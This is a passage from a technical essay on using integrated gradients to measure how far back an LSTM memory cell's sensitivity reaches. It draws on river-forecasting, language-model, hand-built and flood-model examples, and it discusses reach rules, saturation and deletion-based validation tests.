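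These restrictions have to be in place during training. Setting the forget gates to 1 in an existing LSTM would change its memory cells, so the attributions would explain a different network. Someone who wants to understand a trained river model can't use this approach without training a new one.

RUDDER's main method credits each step with the change in the predicted reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred this to integrated gradients. They point out that integrated gradients uses information from later in the sequence, so the reward for an action can vary with what happens afterwards. On three artificial tasks, RUDDER used an LSTM without forget or output gates and learned significantly faster than the competing methods. Because the credit came from changes in the prediction, these experiments don't show how well integrated gradients works on the restricted LSTM.

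## Measuring how far back the influence reaches

Integrated gradients gives 1,825 signed attributions for one memory cell in the river network. Often we only want to know how many days back the weather still mattered to the cell. This requires reducing the attributions to a single length of time, and two sensible rules for doing so can give very different lengths for the same cell.

### From a table of attributions to a profile over time

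To study timing, one first combines the features $k$ within each step $s$, either with their signs or without:

$$S_s = \sum_k A_{s,k}, \qquad R_s = \sum_k |A_{s,k}|$$

The signed sum $S_s$ measures how much that day's inputs raised or lowered the cell's value, so adding it over the days of December gives December's contribution to the cell's value in March. The absolute sum $R_s$ measures how strongly the day's inputs affected the cell in either direction.

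The absolute sum usually measures reach better than the signed sum, in which contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose that on one day snowfall adds 0.40 to the cell and temperature subtracts 0.38. The signed sum is 0.02, so the day looks almost irrelevant, while the absolute sum is 0.78. Kratzert and colleagues used signed sums in 2019, which may have hidden days like this.

Some experimental evidence supports ignoring the sign of an attribution when looking for influential inputs. When Jang and colleagues removed intensive-care measurements one at a time, integrated gradients scored 0.342 with the measurements ordered by absolute attribution, but only 0.248 with them ordered by signed attribution.

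Absolute sums can also exaggerate influence. The river network receives both the minimum and the maximum temperature, which carry much the same information. If one gets an attribution of 0.5 and the other −0.5, the absolute sum is 1.0, even though the net effect of temperature may be small. It makes sense to add the signed attributions of such closely related features before taking absolute values. The same applies to the dimensions of a word's embedding, which have no separate meaning.

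The next step is to divide by the total, so that the profile sums to 1:

$$p_s = \frac{R_s}{\sum_r R_r}$$

Signed sums can give misleading shares because positive and negative contributions cancel. If old weather contributed +5 and recent weather −4, the cell changed by 1, so old weather's share comes out as 500 percent.

The order of operations matters when averaging attributions over many sequences. If one averages before taking absolute values, a storm that raises the cell's value in one year can cancel a storm that lowers it in another. If one averages before normalising each sequence, the years in which the cell's value changed most dominate the result.

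Even an average of normalised profiles can mislead. Suppose 90 percent of the attribution falls within 22 steps in half of the sequences and within 230 steps in the other half, with a steady decay in both. In the average profile, 90 percent falls within 161 steps, which matches none of the sequences. It's safer to compute the reach of each sequence separately, then report the median and quartiles. Kratzert and colleagues did this for each day of the year, which revealed the seasonal pattern in the two river basins.

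### Two rules for the same leaky cell

The 2019 rule, which I'll call the change rule, was to scan from the oldest day and stop at the first day-to-day change of more than 0.002. An alternative, the 90 percent rule, is to count back from the target step until the days cover 90 percent of the absolute attribution.

A leaky cell with a constant input of 1 and a baseline of 0 makes the comparison easy. If the cell keeps a fraction $f$ of its content at each step, the input from $n$ steps ago has an attribution of $f^n$. The attribution changes by $f^n(1-f)$ between neighbouring steps, and the most recent $n$ steps hold a fraction $1-f^n$ of the total. For a very long sequence, the two rules give:

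| Fraction kept per step | Reach by the change rule | Reach by the 90 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 160 | 230 |
| 0.999 | none | about 2,300 |
| 1 | none | 90 percent of the sequence, however long |

The change rule fails for the cells that retain information longest. A cell that keeps everything gives every past step the same attribution, so there is no change to detect and the rule returns no reach. A cell that keeps 0.999 of its contents at each step has the same problem, since its attribution changes by at most 0.001 from one step to the next. With these inputs, the change rule can't return more than about 183 steps for any leaky cell.

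Real weather is less regular, which helps the change rule. If the inputs alternate between 0 and 1, neighbouring attributions differ by roughly the size of the attribution, and the reach of the 0.99 cell rises from 160 to about 618 steps, even though the cell's memory is the same in both cases. The rule therefore partly measures how much the weather varied from day to day.

It also depends on the size of the inputs:

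| Constant input | Change rule, 0.9 kept | Change rule, 0.99 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | none |
| 1 | 37 | 160 |
| 10 | 58 | 389 |

With an input of 0.1, the cell with the shorter memory appears to have the longer reach. The 90 percent rule gives 22 and 230 in every row, because multiplying all the attributions by ten doesn't change their shares of the total. In an LSTM, larger inputs also change the gates, so the reach itself may change, but the 90 percent rule doesn't add an artificial change.

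The threshold of 0.002 is also a problem when the target is a memory cell, because Kratzert and colleagues chose it for an output measured in standard deviations. A cell's value is not in those units, and two cells can differ greatly in scale.

The threshold does keep out noise, though, whereas the 90 percent rule counts it. For the 0.9 cell with 365 days of input, if numerical error adds 0.005 to every day's absolute attribution, each addition is only half a percent of the latest day's attribution, but together they raise the reach from 22 to 129 days. Before trusting a long reach, one should therefore check whether the old attributions shrink with more integration steps.

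A single number also can't describe the shape of the profile. It takes no extra work to report the span that holds half of the attribution alongside the span that holds 90 percent. For the leaky cells, the half spans are 7 and 69 steps. If a cell's half span is short but its 90 percent span is much longer, the cell may combine a quick response with a slowly decaying memory.

### The limit set by the forget gate

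If an LSTM cell's forget gate stays at 0.99, about 5 percent of a value written to the cell remains after 300 steps, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. This calculation comes from a public exchange in 2023 about how much a river-forecasting LSTM can retain.

The exchange concerned HydroLSTM, a modified LSTM that De la Fuente, Ehsani and colleagues introduced in *Towards Interpretable LSTM-based Modelling of Hydrological Systems* (2023). Its gates receive the weather of many past days directly, instead of only the current day's, so the network needs fewer memory cells. Its learned weights show which past days affect the gates.

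In his *Comment on “Towards Interpretable LSTM-based Modelling of Hydrological Systems”* (2023), Grey Nearing, a hydrologist who has worked with Kratzert on river LSTMs, objected that giving the network direct access to past weather makes it less like a river basin, because yesterday's rain affects soil only through the water the soil now holds. He was also not surprised that a network with this access needs less memory.

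Nearing used the forget-gate calculation to argue that an LSTM gains little from much more than 300 days of input. He urged the HydroLSTM team to test how far back a network stays sensitive to its inputs, and recommended integrated gradients for this.

In their *Response to Grey Nearing's comments*, De la Fuente and colleagues agreed that the forget gate cuts off the past and that gradients provide effectively the same information as their new weights, but they defended HydroLSTM as easier to read. They also replied that a river basin's memory can exceed 365 days, the usual length of the input, so a standard LSTM misses useful information from before that.

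Nearing's 5 percent is a good warning but not a hard limit. He called a gate of 0.99 very optimistic, but the equations allow a gate of 0.999, which leaves 74 percent after 300 steps. The calculation also covers only the direct route from cell to cell, and feedback through the hidden state can make a signal last longer. Finally, many small remainders add up, so in the 0.99 cell with constant input, the inputs from more than 300 steps ago together still supply 5 percent of the cell's value.

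The length of the training window is a separate limit on this reach. According to the HydroLSTM paper, *Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems* (2024), modellers commonly train on windows that start from a zero state, then run the network over the whole test period without resetting it. The network can then carry information for longer than a year, but it was trained on only one year at a time. A short reach in such a network is therefore weak evidence of how long past conditions affect the river.

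HydroLSTM's results don't settle how much long memories matter. An anonymous referee pointed out that 64 days of past weather worked practically as well as 256, except where forecasts were poor. But HydroLSTM also has a memory cell, which could have carried the older information.

### Attribution by lag across 531 basins

Nearing cited a paper he co-authored, *A note on leveraging synergy in multiple meteorological data sets* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2021), as an example of measuring an LSTM's sensitivity to past inputs. The team trained LSTMs with 256 memory cells on 531 American basins. Each network received daily precipitation estimates from three data sets (Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS), along with other weather variables and fixed properties of the basins.

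They then attributed every daily forecast in a ten-year test period to the precipitation of the preceding 365 days, using a baseline of zero precipitation. This gave 1,095 attributions for each of almost two million forecasts. They averaged the attributions by lag, the number of days between the precipitation and the forecast.

The average attribution fell smoothly as the lag grew. At a lag of zero, however, the network had learned not to use the Maurer data, which are often offset from Daymet by a day. In 325 of the 531 basins, the two datasets agreed better after the researchers shifted Maurer by one day. The attributions therefore reflected a real misalignment in the data, and this is better evidence for the method than the smooth decay, which almost any measure would produce.

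The study doesn't convert the decay into a memory length in days. Its main curve averages over all basins and seasons, so it can't show whether some forecasts depended on much older precipitation than others. Like the 2019 day counts, the curve describes the network's output, not a memory cell.

One remark in the study supports normalising. The researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and the curves had similar shapes but often different scales. A fixed threshold such as 0.002 could therefore produce different reaches for these networks even if the relative influence of each lag were the same.

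### Why a measured reach can be short

If old inputs have almost no attribution, there are three main explanations:

| Cause | What happened | What integrated gradients can do |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The old input no longer affects the cell, or never did | Nothing to repair, since the short reach is correct |
| Saturation | The old input matters, but the gradient at the actual input is near zero | Often recovers it by averaging gradients along the path |
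| Cut window | The calculation left out older inputs | Nothing, since inputs outside the window get no attribution |

Saturation can badly distort a profile. Suppose a cell stores $\tanh(x)$ for each input and keeps 0.99 of its content per step. It received an input of 3 a hundred steps ago and an input of 0.5 just now, with zeros in between. Gradient times input gives the old input 0.011 and the new one 0.393, so the old input gets under 3 percent of the total. Integrated gradients gives them 0.364 and 0.462, so the old input gets 44 percent. By the 90 percent rule, the reach is one step with gradient times input and 101 steps with integrated gradients.

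If only the final reading of the cell saturates, the plain gradient shrinks by the same factor for every past input, so the normalised profile and the measured reach stay the same. Saturation changes the measured reach when it affects some steps more than others, as it did in this example.

Integrated gradients can also make the measured reach shorter. When it assigns attribution to recent inputs for holding a forget gate open, the older input that wrote the memory gets a smaller share. This is the likely reason if the fixed-gate calculation gives a much longer reach.

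If longer sequences are available, it is easy to detect a window that cuts off earlier influence. For a leaky cell that keeps 0.999 per step, the 90 percent rule gives a reach of 322 steps with a 365-step window and 628 with a 730-step window. The reach nearly doubles with the window, so it mostly reflects the window's length. For the 0.99 cell, the reach with a 365-step window is 209, already close to its full 230. If the network was trained only on short windows, a longer one may push it into states that never occurred in training, and no attribution method can reveal a memory that the network didn't learn.

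### The vanishing-saliency experiments

The best-known evidence that gradients miss old inputs in LSTMs comes from Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They used saliency, the absolute value of the output's plain gradient with respect to each input. They argue that the effect of one hidden state on the next reduces to

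$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_t) \odot f_t$$

once the terms that contain recurrent weights have died out. Since all three factors are at most 1, the product over many steps shrinks towards zero.

Multiplying this expression over many steps overstates the loss. With an output gate of 0.9, a cell value of 1 and a forget gate of 0.99, the expression equals about 0.37 per step, and the product after ten steps is about 0.00005. But on the direct route, only the forget gate acts on the signal at each step. The output gate and the tanh apply once, when the network reads the cell at the end, so about 0.34 remains after ten steps. Ismail and colleagues' conclusion that the forget gate controls how much saliency survives still holds for this route.

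They tested the idea on artificial sequences with 100 steps and 100 features. The sequences were random noise, except for a box of values that the researchers raised in one class and lowered in the other. The network had to tell the two classes apart, so only the box mattered. The match between the saliency map and the data could range from 0 to 1:

| Position of the box | LSTM accuracy | LSTM saliency match | Match with the proposed remedy |
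|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The LSTM's accuracy on the early box was 53.4 percent, which is close to guessing when there are two classes. It had learned almost nothing about the box, so a saliency map that ignored the box was correct, and the result doesn't demonstrate a failure of saliency. The same is true of three other data sets in the main results, on which the LSTM's accuracy was between 49 and 52 percent.

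The middle box is much better evidence. The LSTM classified 98.6 percent of the sequences correctly, which it could only do by using the box, yet the saliency map in the example shown highlights only the last few steps.

I'd be careful with the match scores. They depend on the overall size of the gradients, so a faint map in the right place also scores close to zero. An LSTM with max pooling classified the early box with 99.9 percent accuracy but had a match of only 0.002. Decay over time is unlikely to explain that low score, because max pooling gives the output a short route to the hidden state from any step, including the early ones.

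The brain-scan experiment avoids this problem. Volunteers performed a task in a scanner and then rested, and an LSTM had to identify the task from the whole recording. Networks trained only on the rest period did no better than chance, so the useful information came from the task period. Yet when the LSTM's features were ranked by saliency, more than 70 percent of the top tenth came from the rest period, and removing that tenth reduced the LSTM's accuracy by only 2 percent.

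Removing the features that the modified network had found salient lowered the standard LSTM's accuracy by 6 percent. So the LSTM had retained and used features that its own gradients ranked too low.

Ismail and colleagues used saliency to represent gradient methods in general and did not test integrated gradients. Treating saliency as representative is a large assumption, because integrated gradients was designed for cases where the gradient at the actual input is misleading. If saturation hid the middle box, averaging gradients over the path should recover at least part of it, but we can't tell from these experiments how much.

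### A remedy that changes the network

The proposed remedy, input-cell attention, gives the LSTM at each step a weighted mixture of all inputs so far, instead of only the current input. The last step then has a direct connection to the first input, so the gradient no longer has to travel through the memory cells.

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), one referee objected that gradients through the LSTM still vanish and that the improvement comes from attention in the last steps. Another asked what would happen if attention were used alone, without the LSTM.

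In response, Ismail and colleagues applied attention only to the last ten steps. Saliency lasted longer than in a plain LSTM but eventually vanished, and they concluded that the network needs attention at every step. The first referee was still not convinced because the sudden change in the LSTM's inputs could also have caused the result.

I think the objection is decisive for anyone studying memory cells. Input-cell attention may help build a network whose output is easier to explain. But if a cell can receive December's weather directly in March, a large attribution to December no longer means that the cell has stored it since then. HydroLSTM has the same drawback, because its gates also receive past inputs directly.

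### Measuring memory with the state's gradient

A simpler measure of memory asks how sensitive the current state is to a past input. *Learning to Remember More with Less Memorization* (2019) uses the norm, or overall size, of the derivative:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

The paper derives a constant $\lambda$ that limits how this quantity changes with each step into the past. If $\lambda$ is below 1, sensitivity shrinks by at least that factor per step, and the LSTM's gates help by bringing $\lambda$ closer to 1. Le's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Memory and attention in deep learning*, includes derivations for linear systems, standard recurrent networks and LSTMs.

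A norm of zero means that small changes to the actual input don't affect the state. The paper takes this to mean that the state doesn't remember the input, but saturation can also make the norm zero for an input that the state does remember.

An input that equals its baseline gets zero attribution, no matter how sensitive the cell is to it. Sensitivity is therefore a better guide than attribution to what a cell can remember, as long as saturation isn't a problem.

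*State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* (Verwimp et al., 2018) applied this idea to the 256 memory cells of an LSTM language model trained on about 900,000 words of English text. For each delay $\tau$, the researchers computed the gradient of every cell with respect to every dimension of the embedding of the word $\tau$ positions earlier, then averaged these matrices over the text.

Singular value decomposition of each average matrix finds the directions in the embedding space that most strongly affect the cells. The largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the strength of the best-preserved direction, and the sum of all singular values measures the total effect.

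Both fell sharply over about five words, but some effect remained after more than 20. The memory also became more selective at longer delays. At 29 words, the strongest direction accounted for 16 percent of the sum, more than at short delays. In a second model, which used embeddings trained separately on a much larger collection of news text, it accounted for 50 percent.

Verwimp and colleagues also measured $\sigma_1$ at a delay of zero, when the model had only just read the word, and found values of 1.95 for pronouns, 1.66 for nouns and 1.44 for adverbs. Pronouns therefore have a strong immediate effect on the cells. The paper reports that the model remembers pronouns best, but these values don't establish that the effect of pronouns lasts longer.

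The averaging may make the memory look shorter than it is. If a word raises a cell in one sentence and lowers it in another, the two gradients cancel in the average matrix, even though the word influenced the cell both times. Taking the norm of each matrix before averaging would avoid this, but would lose the shared directions that the analysis was meant to find.

Scale is also a problem here, because words may differ a lot along one direction of the embedding space and very little along another, so equal gradients don't imply equal effects. Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq corrected for this in a follow-up paper, *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models* (2020), by normalising the gradients so that all directions had the same variance. Integrated gradients instead accounts for scale by multiplying each average gradient by the input's distance from its baseline.

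The follow-up also cites studies that measured memory by removing or limiting context. In one, LSTM language models used about 200 words of context on average. In another, predictions stopped improving once the model had about 40 words of context. These studies used different models and tests, so their results are compatible with the sharp drop after five words. A model may quickly lose most of its information about a typical word and still benefit from the few words it keeps.

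## Testing whether the attribution is right

Completeness is a single equation, but a memory cell in the river network has 1,825 attributions, so infinitely many wrong answers satisfy it. The leaky cell from earlier, for example, ended at 9.29 with shares of 7.29, 0, 0 and 2, but shares of 2, 0, 0 and 7.29 have the same sum.

Shares can mislead even when they are computed correctly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that methods with completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a network responds to changes near the actual input. For example, let $F(x) = 4x - 3x^2$, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. The input's share is positive, $F(1) - F(0) = 1$, but the slope at 1 is −2, so raising the input further would lower $F$.

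The share is still a correct account of the change from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then evaluating the network many times to answer it. Testing an attribution also requires an answer from another source, which can come from building a network by hand so that its workings are known, or from changing a trained network's inputs and running it again.

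### LSTMs built by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four LSTMs by hand instead of training them. All four solve their tasks perfectly, so a strange attribution can't come from a trick learned in training.

| Task | Question about the string | Expected attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Does it have more a's than b's? | Equal sizes, with opposite signs for a and b |
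| Subsequence | Does it contain ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other symbols in between? | Nonzero only for symbols in such a pair |
| Brackets | Which closing bracket must come next? | Largest for the last unclosed bracket |

The counting network has one memory cell with all its gates held open. Each "a" adds 0.46 to the cell and each "b" subtracts 0.46.

Hao built two networks for the subsequence task. The counter network has seven cells, four that count the a's, b's, c's and d's, and three that count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair. An input gate controls each of these three, so a b increases its pair counter only if an a came before it. The automaton network simulates a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. Its forget gates are always closed, so it rewrites its cells at every step and passes the machine's current state through the hidden state.

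The bracket network stores the unclosed brackets as a stack, a list in which the newest item comes off first. To hold up to $k$ brackets, it uses $k$ cells for the brackets, $k$ for the stack's height and one to mark an empty stack.

### How the methods did

Hao tested integrated gradients, with a baseline of zeros, against four other methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion, which sets one input to zero and records the change. All the attributions explained the networks' outputs.

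On the counting task, only integrated gradients and gradient times input fully matched expectations. Occlusion gave scores with the right signs, but smaller ones for whichever symbol was rarer. The plain gradient gave zero for every symbol because its values for the a and b entries of each input vector cancel. Relevance propagation gave zero to opening stretches with equal numbers of a's and b's, apparently because the cell returns to zero there.

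For the subsequence task, Hao also ran a deletion test on 100 random strings. The test removed the highest-scoring symbol, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no pair remained. These are the average shares of the string removed, so lower is better:

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
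| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients scored close to the best possible on one network and hardly better than chance on the other, although the two networks' answers match on every string.

The baseline explains much of this. In the counter network, an all-zero input leaves every counter unchanged, as if the symbol weren't there. In the automaton network, it wipes the memory, because the forget gates are closed and the step writes nothing new. In the string acb, setting the irrelevant c to zero therefore erases the memory of the a. There is some reason to credit the c, since it carries the state to the next step, but the deletion test measures something different because it removes the symbol from the string entirely.

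On the bracket task, only relevance propagation consistently highlighted the matching bracket. Occlusion did so only sometimes. All three gradient-based methods gave only zeros, which Hao attributes to saturation.

The exact integrated gradients attributions can't all be zero. When a bracket is open, the correct closing bracket scores about 0.76, compared with 0 on the baseline, so the attributions have to sum to about 0.76. For example, with a single open bracket, a stack of size 4 and the gate constant of 50 from the other networks, the candidate value at point $\alpha$ on the path would be $\tanh(800\alpha)$, which completes 96 percent of its rise in the first 0.25 percent of the path. A hundred evenly spaced points would miss almost all of this rise, leaving a completeness gap close to 100 percent.

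Numerical error also explains a result that Hao treats as evidence against the method. Three versions of the counter network scaled their inputs by 8, 16 and 64. Their counters' increments differed by less than 0.001, yet integrated gradients gave them qualitatively different scores. The network uses its inputs only after multiplying them by the scale, so raising the scale from 8 to 64 just extends the integration path into a region where every tanh is flat. The exact attributions of the three networks agree to within about a millionth, so the different scores must come from using too few points to approximate the integral.

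### What this implies for memory cells

The hand-built networks are also good tests of cell attributions because their design determines what each cell should contain. The shares below come from small calculations using the published weights.

When the target is the counting network's cell, each a gets an attribution of 0.46 and each b gets −0.46, whatever the rest of the string. This is correct, because the network adds 0.46 to the cell for each a and subtracts 0.46 for each b. When the target is the output, each a in the string aaaa gets only 0.24, because the final tanh compresses the total. A cell can therefore be easier to explain correctly than the output that depends on it.

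The cell that counts b's after an a is a harder case. After the string ab it holds 0.59, and integrated gradients attributes 91 percent of that to the a and 9 percent to the b. The input gate opens when the hidden value for a's passes 0.5, and a single a raises that value to just 0.54. The gate therefore stays mostly closed for the first 88 percent of the integration path. By the time it opens, the value the b writes is already almost at full size, so most of the attribution goes to the a. Hao likewise notes that the b's in two similar strings got positive scores that were difficult to see.

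The fixed-gate calculation would give the b all the credit, which is the better answer if the question is which symbol the cell counted. But in the automaton network it would credit only the latest symbol, because all older symbols act through the gates. Checking the forget gates on the actual run can help in choosing between the two calculations. If they are almost closed, the cell can't be holding old content from one step to the next, so the network must carry its memory through the hidden state.

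Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built 14 graph networks by hand, each to detect one pattern of atoms in a molecule, and found no errors on millions of real molecules. For 11 of the 14 networks, integrated gradients with the better-behaved of two output functions ranked every atom in the pattern above every atom outside it in all tested molecules. In one failure, a carbon outside the pattern scored higher than some atoms inside it, although changing that carbon alone never affected the prediction. On the path from the baseline, the output was briefly sensitive to the carbon near the point where the network switches its answer, and integrated gradients added those gradients to the carbon's score.

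Matuszek and colleagues also rebuilt one network with redundant calculations. The rebuilt network made the same predictions on real molecules, but its attributions spread to irrelevant atoms. The researchers caution that these examples show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens in trained networks.

### Replacing inputs and running the network again

Nobody knows the right answer for a trained river network, but one can still intervene. To test the attributions of a set of inputs $S$, replace them with their baseline values, run the network up to step $t$ and compare the change in the cell with the attributed amount:

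$$\Delta_S = F(x) - F(x_{S \to x'}) \qquad \text{against} \qquad \sum_{i \in S} A_i$$

The two are equal if the inputs act on the cell independently. If they interact, even correct attributions will differ from the measured changes.

Suppose the value of a snow cell depends on a storm $p$ and a cold spell $q$ through $c = 0.2p + 0.6pq$. Both inputs are 1 and both baselines are 0, so the cell's value is 0.8.

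| Replaced with baseline | Cell afterwards | Drop | Attributed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cold spell | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The separate drops add up to 1.4, although the cell had only 0.8 to lose. The excess of 0.6 is the interaction between the two inputs, which removing each alone counts twice. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, use the standard formula for it to study rain and coastal water levels:

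$$I = v(p,q) - v(p,0) - v(0,q) + v(0,0) = 0.8 - 0.2 - 0 + 0 = 0.6$$

Here $v$ is the cell's value with the stated inputs. If we remove the inputs one at a time and average the drop in $v$ over both orders, the average is (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5 for the storm and (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3 for the cold spell, the same as their attributions. The match is exact because the interaction is a simple product. With sharp gates it would be only approximate.

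Removing one input at a time can also understate an input's importance. In the string aacb, removing either a changes nothing because the other still forms a pair with the b, so occlusion gave both a's a score of zero in Hao's counter network. Removing both would show that the network needs at least one.

For a whole sequence, a deletion curve is more informative than single removals. It is made by ranking the inputs by absolute attribution, replacing the top 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent, and recording the cell's value each time. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen inputs should change the cell's value much less. Another control is to replace the inputs furthest from the baseline first, since integrated gradients multiplies by this distance and could score well just by picking those inputs. It is best to replace inputs with positive and negative attributions separately, or to replace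 one input at a time as in TIMING's test, because positive and negative effects on the cell can cancel.

### Replacements that never occur in the data

Removing only a storm's rain can create unrealistic weather, as can the path from the baseline. The change in the cell then includes both the effect of losing the storm and the cell's response to an odd combination of inputs.

It is safer to replace all five measurements for the storm's days with those from the same dates in another year, and to repeat this with several years. The attributions must then use the same replacement days as their baseline, or they won't be comparable with the measured effect of removing the storm. If that effect changes greatly with the replacement year, the result from any single year is weak evidence for or against the attribution.

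Zheng and colleagues set no such limits when they let an algorithm change any input of their flood networks to push the forecast over a high-water threshold. The algorithm succeeded in every rain-group case, but at least 99.8 percent of its solutions contained negative rainfall.

Deletion results can also conflict with a known answer. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used artificial series with a planted informative stretch. Attributions for one class often got better deletion-type scores, while attributions for the other class matched the planted stretch more closely. Neither measure is automatically right, since a trained network may not use the planted stretch.

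### A flood network and a weather network

Zheng and colleagues tested integrated gradients on networks that forecast the highest water level over the next 48 hours in the canals around Miami. For each forecast, they added increasing amounts of rain and of storm surge to the same network's inputs to find which would push the peak over the threshold more easily. They then checked whether integrated gradients, with a zero baseline and 32 steps, ranked the same driver first.

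The table gives the average agreement over three training runs (two for the graph network at the surge stations). The "constant answer" is always the driver that is more often the easier one.

| Network | Rain stations | Constant answer | Surge stations | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 92% | 94% | 77% | 96% |
| Hybrid of Transformer and physics | 77% | 77% | 84% | 70% |
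| Water balance with neural correction | 100% | 100% | 66% | 59% |
| Water balance only | 100% | 100% | 64% | 58% |

Integrated gradients reached 92 percent agreement, slightly less than always answering "rain" would. In the graph and hybrid networks, it was wrong at the rain stations every time surge was the easier driver. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agreement rates aren't evidence that the method ranks drivers correctly.

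However, integrated gradients divides up the current forecast, while the search adds water that isn't in it. If the current surge is close to zero, its attribution will be small even if another 30 centimetres would cause a flood. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against using integrated gradients for what-if questions, but weaker evidence that it divides the current forecast incorrectly. The comparison also used outputs from networks that aren't LSTMs, so it doesn't measure how accurate integrated gradients is for a memory cell.

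Lucatelli and colleagues ran deletion tests that suit the method better. Their weather network has about 4.8 million input values in 166 fields, each holding one variable at one time over the whole globe. They replaced inputs with their training averages, starting with the most highly attributed, and measured how far the forecast at one location moved. As controls, they removed inputs in random order and in order of size. They never removed the value that the network copies straight to the output, because any ranking that put it first would have looked good.

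They did this for 50 random forecasts and for 50 with very large errors. In both groups, inputs with high attributions moved the forecast more than the controls did. They also removed each of the 166 fields on its own and correlated the resulting changes with the fields' shares of the attribution. Attribution predicted these changes better than the size of the input did. This is good evidence that integrated gradients found inputs that the network used. However, the attributions were again for an output, and there were only two past time steps to choose from.

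### Recent tests on recurrent networks

Test results for attribution methods on recurrent networks used to look poor. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), removing the inputs that these methods ranked highest did not clearly affect an LSTM's accuracy more than removing random inputs did.

Two benchmarks from 2026 are more encouraging. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on hospital records, using three networks and three prediction tasks. Two of the networks were the recurrent StageNet and a version of it with an attention layer. Integrated gradients beat random rankings in all nine combinations of network and task, while DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than random rankings in three.

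Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained LSTMs to predict how many cycles a jet engine has left from 30 cycles of sensor data. Zeroing the 20 percent of inputs ranked highest by each method moved the prediction by 35.8 cycles for integrated gradients and 35.3 for occlusion. On two harder data sets with six operating conditions, occlusion did clearly better, moving the prediction by 61 cycles against 42 on one and 52 against 35 on the other. The results don't include a random ranking, so we can't tell how much of this movement would come from zeroing any 20 percent of inputs. Occlusion also has an advantage in this test because it ranks inputs by what happens to the prediction when they are set to zero.

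Other benchmarks offer ways to test whether attribution falls on the right time steps. *Temporal Functional Circuits* (2026) trained a non-recurrent network on an artificial series that depended on its own values 3 and 12 steps earlier. Integrated gradients ranked one of those two steps in the top five of 96 past steps, and both in the top ten. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a Python package that generates series with known informative stretches, and one of its scores is the fraction of the total attribution that falls inside them. Both tests would work with an LSTM, though a memory cell needs its own deletion test to confirm that it stores the planted signal.

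### Controls that can expose a false result

If a finding applies to how LSTMs store snow in general, and not just to one trained network, it should reappear in networks trained from different random initial weights. Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.63 between the integrated-gradients attributions of two such LSTMs. To compare memory cells, one must first match them by their values over many sequences, because cell 4 in one network need not correspond to cell 4 in another.

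Low agreement doesn't prove that either attribution is wrong, because the networks may use different inputs. This is likely when inputs carry nearly the same information, such as minimum and maximum temperature. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here "complete" describes the ranking, not the sum of the shares. Adding up the shares of closely related inputs before comparing networks avoids some of this disagreement.

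**Random weights.** If an attribution looks the same after the network's weights are scrambled, it reflects the input or the network's design rather than what the network learned. Lucatelli and colleagues scrambled all the weights with five different seeds. The trained network's attributions resembled those of the scrambled networks less than the scrambled networks' attributions resembled each other, which is the desired result.

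Zheng and colleagues used Shapley values in Miami and found a case closer to failure. For networks with built-in physics, the cutoff for the largest tenth of surge contributions at tidal stations was already 5 to 6 centimetres before any training, compared with 7 to 12 afterwards, so much of the apparent finding came from the networks' design. An LSTM also has built-in tendencies, since a forget gate near 1 produces a long memory whatever the other weights are.

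*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) scrambles the weights of time-series networks one layer at a time, starting at the output, and cites a warning against relying on this check alone. Scrambling the output layer is pointless for a memory cell, because the cell doesn't depend on that layer, so the weights to scramble are those of the gates and the candidate.

Moving an input to a different time step should change its attribution predictably. In the leaky cell, moving the input of 10 from step 1 to step 2 raises its attribution from 7.29 to 8.1, because it decays for one less step. If a river network's attributions stay on the same dates after a stormy week is swapped with a dry one, something is wrong with the code or the baseline. Swapping whole weeks within a season keeps the weather more realistic than shuffling all 365 days.

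Adding a little measurement noise to the inputs shouldn't change how an attribution method ranks them. Nguyen and colleagues added noise of 0.05 standard deviations and found a rank correlation of about 0.98 between the attributions before and after, for all three of integrated gradients, occlusion and attention weights. But deleting the inputs with the highest attention weights changed the attention network's prediction by only 12.6 cycles. Passing this check is therefore weak evidence that the attributions are right, though failing it would be a bad sign.

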